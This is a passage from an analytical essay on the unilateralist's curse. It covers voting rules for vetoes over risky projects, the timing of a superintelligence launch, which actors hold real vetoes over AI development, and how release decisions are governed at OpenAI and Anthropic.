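### Dissenters who are right

The obvious worry about conformity is that lone dissenters have sometimes been right, to everyone's great benefit. Bostrom and colleagues raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most people with access presumably thought the documents should stay secret. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have kept quiet.

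"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" offers several replies to the claim that lone action has done more good than harm. People may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget those who did harm. The imagined vote could include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted the papers published. And even if the claim is true, the reason may be that people were otherwise too timid. Past scholars, for instance, may have deferred so much to authority that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence.

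The second reply is the weakest, because a dissenter who may choose the electorate can nearly always find one that agrees with her. The reply about timidity is better, but it makes the principle depend on the group. Bostrom and colleagues accept this, and say that conformity would make things worse wherever people are already too reluctant to act alone. A veto holder who faces nine impatient colleagues across a table may well be too reluctant, while one who sends an anonymous refusal to strangers probably isn't.

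A lone objector can be more likely to be right when veto holders tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that five naive holders judge equal numbers of projects worth 1 and −1, with independent errors of the usual size. When exactly one of them objects, she is right only 0.7% of the time, because the other four would all have had to misjudge a bad project independently. If the holders' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the same misleading evidence can lead all four to make that mistake, and the lone objector is right about 14% of the time. That could justify a block if letting a bad project through did ten times as much harm as losing a good one.

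Dissenters who turn out to be right are therefore likely to come from groups that don't fit the model's assumptions. The others may share a bias or a source of bad information, or the dissenter may have seen something they haven't. A veto holder can check for some of this. If her objection rests on a document that nobody else has read, she can show it to the others, and if they still approve, their consent should count for more. If secrecy prevents her from showing it, she has better grounds for using her veto, because the others consented without seeing the evidence that worries her.

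More destructive technology would affect the two forms of the curse differently. In the comments on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, one reader argues that lone action is good "until it suddenly isn't", because technology is entering a fundamentally different phase. Another replies that people in every age could have said the same. If the first reader is right and mistakes with new technology are becoming much more destructive, a person who can start a project using such technology alone has more reason to conform, but a person who can veto it has less, because her veto might prevent greater harm.

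## When should the most cautious actor decide?

The most cautious actor should decide if a mistaken start would do far more harm than a mistaken block. For five fairly reliable judges who see equal numbers of good and bad projects, a mistaken start would have to do about 150 times as much harm. If the ratio is smaller, the group does better when it can overrule a lone objector.

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares organisations whose members sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a "polyarchy" a project goes ahead as soon as any one unit accepts it, which is the action form of the curse. In a "hierarchy" every level has to accept it, which is the veto form. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) adds committees that can require any number of approvals. As the share of good proposals rises, a polyarchy improves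 relative to a committee, and a committee improves relative to a hierarchy.

### How many should have to agree

Suppose five actors each misjudge a project 15.9% of the time, as in the earlier example, and good and bad projects are equally common. Each actor votes naively, based on whether she thinks the project is more likely to be good or bad. The last column compares the harm from starting a bad project with the benefit lost by blocking a good one.

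| Approvals needed | Good projects blocked | Bad projects let through | Best rule if a mistaken start costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.01% | 57.8% | 1/4,200 to 1/149 of a mistaken block |
| 2 of 5 | 0.3% | 18.1% | 1/149 to 1/5.3 of a mistaken block |
| 3 of 5 (simple majority) | 3.1% | 3.1% | 1/5.3 to 5.3 times a mistaken block |
| 4 of 5 | 18.1% | 0.3% | 5.3 to 149 times a mistaken block |
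| 5 of 5 (unanimity) | 57.8% | 0.01% | 149 to 4,200 times a mistaken block |

The cut-offs follow from the odds that a single judgement is right, which are 84.1 to 15.9, or about 5.3 to 1. One favourable judgement makes a project 5.3 times as likely to be good as bad, and one unfavourable judgement cancels it out. If the actors split three to two, one favourable judgement is left over, so the odds are 5.3 to 1. Going ahead is then worthwhile if a mistaken start is less than 5.3 times as bad as a mistaken block. If they split four to one, three favourable judgements are left over and the odds are 5.3³, or about 149 to 1. If a mistaken start is more than about 149 times as bad as a mistaken block, the group should go ahead only if all five approve.

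Five approvals give odds of 5.3⁵, or about 4,200 to 1, in favor of the project. If a mistaken start would do more than 4,200 times as much harm as a mistaken block, the group should refuse even a project that all five actors support. In that case, no voting rule can help until the group has better evidence.

The cut-offs also depend on how many proposals are good. If only one in ten is good, each cut-off falls to a ninth of its value, and unanimity becomes the best rule once a mistaken start is about 17 times as bad as a mistaken block. If nine in ten are good, that figure rises to about 1,340. Sah and Stiglitz combine the mix of projects and how bad each mistake is into one number, and show that a committee should require more approvals as this number gets worse.

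More accurate judges should need less agreement to approve a dangerous project. If each of five actors errs only 5% of the time, the odds that one judgement is right are 19 to 1, and requiring unanimity is best only when a mistaken start is at least 6,859 times as bad as a mistaken block. A good judge's objection deserves more weight than a poor judge's, but so do the approvals of the four equally good judges who disagree with her.

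Larger groups should not require unanimity. The decision should depend on how far approvals outnumber rejections. If a mistaken start is 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken block, approvals must outnumber rejections by at least five. A group of five therefore has to be unanimous, but a group of fifteen can go ahead on a vote of ten to five, and a group of 101 on a vote of 53 to 48.

A vote of 53 to 48 is not a reliable basis for a decision about a possible catastrophe, because the calculation assumes that the voters' errors are independent. If all 101 people have read the same misleading report, their votes together may provide little more information than one vote. Even unanimous approval might then justify going ahead only if wrongly starting would do less than about 5.3 times as much harm as wrongly blocking.

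### Counting caution twice

The cut-offs assume that each actor votes only on whether the project is good, and that the voting rule accounts for how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other. But many careful people who think a project is probably safe may still reject it because a mistake could kill people. If everyone applies such a safety margin and the group also requires unanimity, the group counts the same danger twice.

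In the earlier bell-curve example, good projects are worth 1 and bad ones −1. If each of the five actors approves any project she estimates to be worth more than zero, a unanimity rule blocks 57.8% of the good projects. If each approves only projects she estimates to be worth more than 1, unanimity blocks 97%. With that higher threshold, a simple majority rule would block 50% of the good projects and let through about 0.01% of the bad ones. Unanimity with the threshold at zero lets through about the same share of bad projects but blocks more good ones.

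Requiring unanimous support because a project might cause a disaster is a similar mistake if the holders have already included that risk in their estimates. Suppose a holder puts a project's overall value at +1 after weighing a small risk of a terrible accident. Her colleagues can't then argue that the project needs unanimous support because the accident would be so terrible, since she has already allowed for that. They can argue that people usually underestimate such risks, but that is a claim about a shared bias, which would apply to a sole decision-maker too.

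### Extinction and the cost of delay

Human extinction looks like the clearest case for letting the most cautious actor decide, since nobody would be left to correct a mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think superintelligence would almost certainly cause extinction, and in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) they argue for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms. Others think even a one-in-ten chance of extinction would justify an indefinite moratorium.

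In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) replies that one could equally say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 170,000 people already die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases that kill most of them. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

His simplest calculation gives people an average of 40 more years of life without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when:

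(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. Each person would lose 40 years in a fatal launch, but 1,360 years if a safe system were never launched. In this calculation, a mistaken launch is therefore about 1/34 as harmful as a mistaken block. According to the table, five judges should then go ahead if at least two of them think the launch would be safe.

That conclusion depends on assuming that the choice is now or never and that the gain in lifespan is enormous. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 33%. Bostrom also notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. When he allows for this aversion to risk, the best launch date moves later, though not dramatically.

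A temporary block does less harm than a permanent one, but it still does some. Bostrom models a life expectancy of 40 years by giving everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year. If a safe launch came a year late, people would therefore lose an average of about 34 years of life each, nearly as many as the 40 lost in a fatal launch. The model exaggerates the harm of a short delay, because 170,000 people die each day, which is only about 0.75% of the world's population each year. At that rate, a year's delay would lose about 10 years of life per person. A mistaken start would then do about four times as much harm as a mistaken one-year block, so simple majority would still be the best of the five rules.

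The comparison so far counts only people alive now. Unlike a year's delay, extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing. Suppose other disasters have a 0.1% chance each year of destroying humanity's future, and superintelligence would remove those dangers. Mistakenly blocking it for a year would then lose a thousandth of the future's expected value, whereas a fatal launch would lose all of it. A mistaken start would therefore be 1,000 times as bad, which is well within the range where requiring unanimity is best. If the other dangers were ten times greater, requiring four approvals out of five would be better.

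In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the danger of a launch against the dangers of waiting. In his model, waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly percentage increase in the chance of a safe launch exceeds the yearly chance of some other catastrophe. He was surprised by how easily AI risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

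The two approaches can imply very different launch dates. Suppose that launching superintelligence today would carry a 10% risk of extinction and that research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year. Under Bostrom's formula for maximising the life expectancy of existing people, the best choice is to launch immediately. Under Binder's condition, if other catastrophes have a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the best choice is to wait about 22 years, until the risk has fallen to about 1%. Veto holders may therefore disagree about such a launch for reasons that have little to do with errors in their estimates. If one cares mainly about people now alive and another mainly about future generations, the curse doesn't describe their disagreement, because its model assumes that they value the same thing.

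Bostrom doesn't present his calculation as a complete answer. His 2003 work showed that, if future generations count, reducing the risk of extinction can justify very long delays to technology. In a reply to a reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he would not argue that considering only existing people is the correct stance, or the one he would endorse overall.

Even among existing people, the best launch date varies. Those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a safer one, so Bostrom expects them to benefit from an earlier date than people who are young and comfortable. Under a unanimity rule, the veto holder most willing to wait decides when to launch. If the veto holders are all healthy and well paid, they may underestimate how much waiting harms everyone else.

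A delay can also be dangerous. Bostrom lists several ways a pause on AI could backfire. Development might move to less scrupulous actors, or enforcement might require so much control that it pushed the world towards totalitarianism. AI could also advance explosively after a pause if chips and algorithms had kept improving in the meantime. Where these dangers are serious, a mistaken block may lead to catastrophe, which weakens the case for requiring unanimity.

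The best time for caution may therefore be late in development. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the finished system, then slow down as they run out of easier problems. In many of the cases he models, the best plan is a pause of a few months or years at that point. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A veto over the final launch would then be more useful than one over early research, provided its holders could still stop the system by then.

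### A block can end, but a start may be permanent

Bostrom and colleagues called the two forms of the curse formally equivalent, which is true for a single decision. They are not equivalent if the group votes repeatedly and only starting a project is irreversible. A good project that is rejected can still pass later, but each new vote is also another chance for a bad project to be approved.

Suppose five holders vote on a project every year and form completely fresh estimates each time. A project worth 1 has a 42% chance of getting all five approvals in each vote, so it passes after about 2.4 votes on average. Within ten votes it has a 99.6% chance of passing, while a project worth −1 has only a 0.1% chance. Simple majority approves the good project sooner, but it gives the bad one a 27% chance of passing within ten votes. Repeated votes therefore strengthen the case for requiring all five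 approvals. They also make the action form much worse, because if any of the five could start the project alone, a bad one would have a 99.98% chance of starting within ten years.

The main drawback of unanimity is then delay, which grows quickly with the size of the group. Twenty holders would have to vote about 32 times on average to approve the same good project.

Real veto holders don't form fresh estimates every year. They often keep the same advisers and theories, and some may not want to admit that they were wrong. If their errors never changed, a second vote would repeat the first, and the group would permanently block 57.8% of projects worth 1. Real groups fall between these extremes, so a block is reversible only if something can change the holders' minds.

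Test results could help the most cautious actor decide when to lift a block. In one of Bostrom's models, developers test a system each time safety work has reduced its risk by another fifth, and a riskier system is more likely to fail. The best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. Bostrom points out that testing is useful only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results. A veto holder who would block the project whatever the tests showed is blocking it permanently, even if she calls the block temporary.

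Research on elections also supports stricter rules for irreversible choices, although the voters in these models have conflicting interests instead of a common goal. *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* (Messner and Polborn, 2012) models voters who know how an irreversible project would affect them now but not how it would affect them later. They can approve it immediately or wait, learn more and vote again. In the model's symmetric case, simple majority is the best rule if the group has only one chance to decide. With the option to wait, the best rule requires between about 64% and 67% of the vote, however many voters there are.

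Messner and Polborn also found that a society can be worse off for having the option to wait, even under the best voting rule. A single investor can ignore an option she doesn't want, but a voter in a group has to consider what the others will do later. If she expects the group to reject a good project next time, she may vote to start it now, before she knows whether it will help her. A strict voting rule can therefore make people less cautious about projects they expect to be good.

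*Brexit* (Moldovanu and Rosar, 2021) studies repeated votes on whether to leave a union, where leaving is permanent but a decision to remain can be revisited. Under simple majority, voters may choose to leave quickly even when everyone would be better off if the group never left. A voter who expects the others to leave soon anyway sees little value in waiting, so she votes for what suits her today. Requiring a large enough supermajority to leave removes this problem. In their model, requiring too few votes can do much more harm than requiring too many.

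That asymmetry depends on the losing side getting another vote. Moldovanu and Rosar find that the large difference in potential harm disappears if a decision to remain also becomes permanent whenever it wins by a large enough margin. Likewise, if a ban on a technology is as hard to undo as a launch, irreversibility gives no reason to prefer the ban.

Some temporary blocks end on time, as the 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research did, but Bostrom warns of a pause that "calcifies into a de facto permaban". He compares the decision-makers to a swimmer who has decided to go in but hesitates at the edge of the cold water. Each time a launch date arrives, they may prefer to wait a little longer.

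A launch could be delayed repeatedly even if nobody is irrational. Bostrom imagines a world in which the people who control the launch are always fairly young and healthy, so waiting a few more decades suits them. After those decades, other young and healthy people have replaced them. Competition between companies or countries would probably end such a delay, but the scenario is more worrying if one actor or international body controls the timing. A unanimity rule would add to the problem, because a single reluctant member could extend the pause each time.

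### Has acting alone mostly done good?

Critics who think lone action has done more good than harm cite other examples besides Daniel Ellsberg. Ignaz Semmelweis made doctors wash their hands when most of his colleagues saw no need, Harriet Tubman helped enslaved people escape, and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. If these critics are right, society should make it easier to act alone, and giving more people a veto would make it harder.

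The examples support the critics' argument less than they seem to. The slaveholders who opposed Tubman didn't share her goals, so the curse's model doesn't apply to her. Petrov stood in the way of a possible nuclear war by declining to report an attack, so he is a better example of a useful veto than of a useful start. Only Semmelweis fits the argument well, and he could have gone back to the old practice if washing hands had made patients worse.

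Past successes are also weak evidence about the risk of extinction. If a lone actor had destroyed humanity, no one would be left to study it, so the historical record could not contain such a case even if the danger had been considerable.

Still, the critics have a point about ordinary projects. As Armstrong explains, society can tolerate bold decisions when someone can easily stop the project later. Suppose a researcher finds a molecule that might treat malaria but could have side effects. She should almost certainly pass it on for further study, because later stages of drug development are designed to find such dangers. Markets likewise benefit when entrepreneurs try ideas that most people consider worthless, even though most of those ideas fail.

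Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where society has no such protection, such as with risks of rare but extreme disasters, in areas with weak regulation, and with new technologies. His examples include research that makes flu viruses more dangerous, and lead in petrol, which the governments of the 1920s were poorly equipped to control. He thinks future AI will fit all three categories. That supports extra caution about irreversible steps, but gives little reason to let a single objector block early, harmless research.

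### Should everyone at risk have a veto?

If people may refuse risks that others impose on them, then perhaps everyone a project endangers should have a veto over it. This is the extreme case of letting the most cautious actor decide. The argument for it also differs from the one in the table, since the veto is meant to protect people's rights rather than to improve decisions.

*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) shows why adding up harms and benefits can seem unfair. Gas is leaking in a chemical factory. A repairman could stop the leak, but he would have a 90% chance of dying in an explosion afterwards. Releasing the gas instead would give each of 10,000 people nearby a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman would cause 0.9 deaths on average, and releasing the gas would cause 10. Hansson argues that a rational decision-maker may still refuse to send him, because it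 would be unfair to put so much of the danger on one person.

But if everyone could refuse every risk, almost nothing would be allowed. Hansson points out that you could stop anyone from driving in your town, and your neighbour could stop you from heating your house with coal. People would block one another, "creating a society of stalemates". The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* also notes that requiring actual consent would give every member of society a veto.

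If a million people can each veto a harmless project, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of wrongly doing so, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will block it. If a project affected all eight billion people on Earth and each could veto it, even a one-in-a-billion chance of error per person would make a block almost certain.

Ignoring very small risks may not solve the problem. Hansson doubts that a theory of rights can define which risks are small enough to ignore, and cites the philosopher Robert Nozick, who noted that stealing even a penny violates its owner's rights. Asking what people would agree to under fair conditions doesn't solve the problem either, since reasonable people follow different rules under uncertainty.

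Hansson would instead keep the right to refuse but let a fair exchange of risks override it. For example, other people's driving endangers you, but you are allowed to drive too, and you may be better off than in a town without cars. The risks needn't be of the same kind. You might live near a factory whose product you never buy, while someone else lives near one that makes something you use. Hansson requires the exchange to be fair because otherwise a society could leave all its dangerous work to a poor class that gained only slightly from it. His final rule allows a person to be exposed to a risk only if the risk is part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her ...".

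Under this rule, people who want to start a dangerous project must justify it to each person it endangers, but no one person can stop it just by refusing. The standard is demanding for a technology that might kill everyone, because even very large total benefits are not enough to meet it. People who would block the technology must meet the same standard. Someone with a fatal disease that superintelligence might cure is in danger if nobody builds it, and a universal veto over new risks would not let her refuse that danger.

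## What counts as a real veto over AI development?

An actor has a real veto over AI development only if nobody else can do the work without her cooperation. Many people can refuse to take part, but a refusal stops only the plans that need them. If others can carry on, the refusal may delay them or cost them money, but it doesn't stop development.

### The actor nobody can do without

Cooperative game theory, the mathematics of what groups can achieve together, has an exact version of this idea. A coalition is any set of actors, and it wins if its members can get their way without outside help. A veto player belongs to every winning coalition. *Computing the Least-core and Nucleolus for Threshold Cardinality Matching Games* (2014) gives the condition in symbols. If *v* is 1 for a winning coalition and 0 for a losing one, and *N* is the set of all actors, then actor *i* is a veto player when:

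*v*(*N*) = 1 and *v*(*N* without *i*) = 0

A person has a veto if the group succeeds when everyone takes part but fails when everyone except her does. *Sharing Rewards in Cooperative Connectivity Games* (2014) explains why this one check is enough. If all the others together can't succeed, no smaller group of them can either.

An actor has a real veto over an AI project if every available route needs her. A route is one complete way of getting the project done, including the actors whose cooperation it needs. For example, a route to a new frontier model (one at or near the highest level of capability at the time) might need a developer, an investor, a chip maker, an electricity company and a government that permits the work.

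A lot depends on what counts as "available". A company that could build a rival model in ten years offers no way round a block this year. Under the formal check, all the other actors can also pool their resources, which competing companies and hostile states rarely do. An actor might therefore fail the check but still block a project in practice. The sensible procedure is to list the routes that people might really take within a stated period, then look for an actor who is on all of them.

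### How an extra route changes the errors

Suppose X and Z are AI developers that both buy their chips from Y. Either X or Z can build a new model with Y's cooperation, but neither can build it without Y, so only Y has a real veto. Each actor independently misjudges a project 15.9% of the time, as in the earlier examples, and cooperates only if it thinks the project is good.

A good project goes ahead if Y approves it and X and Z don't both reject it. The probability is 0.841 × (1 − 0.159²), or 82%, so the group blocks 18% of good projects. Y's own mistakes account for 15.9 of those 18 points. If the group also includes W, a company that makes its own chips and can build the model alone, Y loses its veto and no one else has one.

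| What the project needs | Who has a real veto | Good projects blocked | Bad projects started |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y and Z | X, Y and Z | 40.4% | 0.4% |
| X and Y, or Y and Z | Y | 18.0% | 4.6% |
| X and Y, or Y and Z, or W alone | nobody | 2.9% | 19.8% |

The new route nearly eliminates mistaken blocks, but the share of bad projects that start rises from about 5% to 20%. Each additional company like W would move the group closer to the action form of the curse.

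In *Solving Cooperative Reliability Games*, Bachrach, Meir and colleagues (2012) apply the same kind of calculation to communication networks whose links sometimes fail. They prove that a veto player remains one however unreliable the other actors are. An actor without a veto can also come close to having one if the only alternative to her is unreliable. Suppose W has a 20% chance of having the skill to build the model. If Y refuses a good project, W completes it only 17% of the time, so Y's refusal blocks the project 83% of the time.

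A small group can also have a veto that no member has alone. In the last row of the table, Y and W can stop any project if they both refuse.

To judge a claim to a veto over AI, we therefore need to know what the actor can block, whether others can get around the block, how long it would last, what she would lose by blocking, and how many others can also block. We also need to know whether she is blocking because she thinks the project is harmful or because she wants something in return.

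### A release, a company, a country or the field

People often say that somebody could "stop AI" when they mean something much smaller. An actor might be able to stop one model's release, all of one company's work, one country's AI industry, or frontier development everywhere. The routes to each should be listed separately because stopping a release, for example, doesn't stop a company from training the model or using it internally.

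Macy's department store in New York is a useful comparison. The store doesn't cover its whole block because the company could not get one corner, which sold for a then-record million dollars in 1911. The corner's owner could veto a store that filled the block, but not a very large store.

In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, the company's work for the US Department of Defense. Two months later Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, counts this among the successes of AI researchers' activism, but adds that the activism had clearly not blocked military AI research and development. The employees helped end one company's part in one project, and the department could look for other suppliers.

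### How closely rivals follow

The best evidence of how soon somebody else could offer an equivalent to a withheld model comes from open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared their scores on a common index of AI capability with those of the best publicly available closed models. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

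Other measures give similar figures. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. After the release of Kimi K3, the newsletter Interconnects judged that the gap had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, from a debated six to nine. The gap is longer for some dangerous skills. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model matched the cybersecurity test performance of the leading closed models from more than half a year earlier.

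Closed competitors can be even closer to the leading developer than open-weight ones. At the end of April, OpenAI's best model scored 60 on Artificial Analysis' index, Google's and Anthropic's each scored 57, and the best open-weight models scored 54 (*Recent open weights model launches*, 2026).

If the leading developer withheld its newest model, the public would probably wait only a few months for one about as capable. That estimate could be too short. Followers may learn from the leader's published methods or train on its model's answers, so they might slow down if the leader stopped. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the true gap wider than the public one. But no plausible correction gives a single developer a veto over the field, and no one can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

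These lags are evidence only about developers. Even if X and Z in the example were one day apart, Y would still have a veto over both, because they buy the same chips. The actors most likely to have a real veto are those that competing developers share, such as a common supplier or a government with authority over all of them.

### Why abstaining is not a veto

A developer that declines to build a model doesn't stop others from building it. By the earlier figures, if five companies can each build, on their own, a harmful model worth −1, the chance that at least one does so is 57.8%. If one company leaves the field for good, the chance falls only to 49.9%. If that company could instead forbid all five to build the model, the model would go ahead only if that company misjudged it, which happens 15.9% of the time.

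Abstaining may also help the companies that continue. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in military uses of AI research, where institutions that decline military money lose out while less restrained competitors gain. In the paper's simple mathematical model, an actor gains more from abandoning restraint when its competitors hold back more. With the default numbers, every actor settles at a restraint of only 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

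Sahoo and colleagues propose formal vetoes over the transfer and use of research as the remedy. Their model assumes that a veto keeps everyone at whatever level of restraint it enforces, which is true only if the veto covers every competitor. They suggest that universities could start by creating veto committees, but such a committee could stop only its own university's work, so other universities and companies could still take the contract. It would still protect researchers who refuse, which may be worthwhile in itself.

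A developer who abstains can still influence others. Other developers may treat her refusal as evidence that the project is dangerous, as they should under the principle of conformity, or governments may take notice. In both cases, the outcome depends on other people's decisions.

The removal test gives the opposite result for a pause. If five companies can each build a model alone, a complete pause needs all five to stop. Each company therefore has a real veto over the pause, although none has a veto over development.

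### Time, cost and the other holders

A real veto lasts only until somebody opens a route around it. If the chance of that is one in five each year, the veto has about an even chance of surviving three years and an 11% chance of surviving ten. Using the veto may shorten its life, because people whose project has just been blocked have a stronger reason to spend money on finding a way around it than people who have never been refused.

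Whether a short block is useful depends on what people do with the time. Three months might be enough to repair a known fault in one model, or to warn the people whose computer systems it could attack, but is unlikely to be enough to negotiate a treaty.

A veto holder can also lose revenue, staff, allies or her position by blocking a project. If she weighs that loss, she will block only projects that look bad enough to justify it. In the bell-curve example, a sole holder who values the loss at 0.5 blocks only when her estimate is below −0.5. She then blocks 6.7% of good projects instead of 15.9%, but lets through 30.9% of bad ones instead of 15.9%. The loss has the same effect as a bias towards optimism. A moderate loss may be useful where many actors can block, since it discourages weak objections. But if there is only one veto holder and the danger is extreme, the same loss could deter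 her from using the veto when people most need it.

The number of other veto holders affects how far a veto holder should correct her estimate. She should count only actors whose refusal would stop the project. When X, Y and Z must all agree, Y is in the same position as a member of the earlier group of three. If good and bad projects are equally common, and blocking a good one is as bad as allowing a bad one, Y should let the project through even if her one judgement of it is unfavourable.

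When Y needs only one of the other two to approve, she learns much less from being decisive. For 97% of good projects and 29% of bad ones, at least one of them approves, so the odds in the project's favour are only about 3.3 to 1. Her own evidence counts more strongly against it, at 5.3 to 1, so she should block it. A committee with a dozen signatures on its approval form may be in the same position if the project could have gone ahead without most of them.

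### Blocking for gain

The veto holders discussed so far have all been judging whether a project is good for everyone. A hold-out may agree that the project is good but refuse until somebody pays her. In game theory, veto players have a lot of bargaining power. Bachrach and colleagues cite the standard result that, if a game has veto players, a division of the gains is stable (no group could do better by breaking away) only when the veto players receive everything. Without a veto player, no division is stable.

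*Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2019) gives an example in which three players can divide a dollar. Player 1 has a veto but needs the support of one of the other two. If she and player 2 agree to give player 2 thirty cents, player 3 can offer to support her for twenty, and player 2 can then offer to do it for ten. The two undercut each other until player 1 has the whole dollar. Patient players who meet repeatedly can sustain a fairer division, unless player 1 can make secret payments. Y could likewise let X and Z undercut each other and take most of the profit from their models, until W offered a way around her.

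A single hold-out usually doesn't want to kill the project, since she earns nothing if it fails. Failure becomes more likely when several holders bargain separately. *The Tragedy of the Anticommons* (Heller, 1998) begins with a puzzle from Moscow after communism, where many shops stood empty while kiosks on the street in front of them were full of goods. In an anticommons, many owners can each exclude the others from a resource, so it goes to waste. This is the reverse of a commons, such as a fishery, which people overuse because many may use it and nobody may exclude the others. Heller found that collecting such scattered rights into a usable whole can be "brutal and slow", and the kiosks were a way to avoid having to do it.

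Separate demands for payment can stop good projects. Suppose the values of projects to their developers are spread evenly from zero to $100 million, and each developer must buy permission at a fixed price from every veto holder. A single holder earns most by charging $50 million, and half the projects go ahead. If five holders set their prices separately, each does best to charge about $16.7 million, given what the others charge. Developers then face a total price of $83.3 million, and only one project in six goes ahead. Together, the five holders earn little more than half of what the single holder would, because each ignores the customers her price drives away from the other four.

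Nobody in this example has misjudged a project, so correcting estimates can't help and may even make things worse. Everyone else's consent suggests that the project is valuable. That gives an honest veto holder a reason to approve, but it gives a hold-out, who is now the last obstacle, a reason to raise her price. Better remedies are to combine the separate rights under one owner, to set the price by a general rule, or to open another route.

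Real actors often have both motives, and a government or company that wants concessions can describe them as safety measures. The conditions it sets are better evidence of its motives than the reasons it gives. If a supplier refuses to sell chips until the developer tests a model for a dangerous ability, the tests could make the project better for everyone. If the supplier would instead drop its objection in return for a share of the profits, that deal would leave the model just as dangerous.

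## Who inside an AI company can stop a model?

At OpenAI, the chief executive makes the final decision to release a model, and a committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can stop the release. The safety advisers can only recommend. Two decision-makers can therefore block a good model, so the curse is weaker than it would be if every safety body had a veto.

### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

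OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its April 2025 policy on severe risks, covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. Staff test each new frontier model for them before release. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the results, judges whether the safeguards are strong enough and sends a recommendation to the chief executive or a person he designates. Whoever receives it makes "all final decisions", including whether to accept any remaining risk.

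The leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who settles their disagreements. The leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster", so worried advisers can't block a model, even if all of them agree. The curse doesn't arise at this stage because the leadership makes a single decision on advice.

Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, the chief executive or his designee still judges what risk is acceptable. The framework sounds stricter than the earlier policy because it says OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough protection. But it refers readers back to that policy for who decides.

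### The committee that can overrule him

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even when a model passes the company's own risk thresholds, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California had reviewed OpenAI's restructuring plan and negotiated conditions before the company turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public mission, in October 2025. The committee already had this power before the restructuring. OpenAI (2025) told governments ahead of that year's Paris AI summit that the committee could delay a release until it was satisfied.

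The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) adds a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. If an ordinary release needs this approval, the committee can block a model by doing nothing. It would have to act to block one if it only had the power to halt releases. Whether an ordinary release needs approval depends on the contract's wording, which OpenAI has not published.

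Both agreements also include terms meant to keep money out of the decision. On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit all of humanity, not stockholders' financial interests. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can observe the corporation's board meetings but can't be one of its directors.

Neither agreement specifies how many votes the committee needs to halt a model. Under Delaware law, a board committee decides by a majority of the members present unless the company's documents provide otherwise. Under that rule, the committee acts as one veto holder. If every member had to approve each release, each would have a veto, and the curse would apply within the committee. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, has asked OpenAI to publish the board resolution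 that defines the committee's authority and to explain which decisions count as "safety and security".

The committee has used its power. Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had delayed models many other times. He said nobody had pushed back. As Not For Private Gain notes, the public doesn't know when or why these delays happened, so it can't tell whether they prevented harm or held up good models.

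Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, elects directors but does not vote on individual models. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since revised, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided whether to release a model. If both had to agree, each could veto a release. Before releasing a model, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the trust. The trust could object, and could later choose different directors, but it had no formal power to block the release.

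### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

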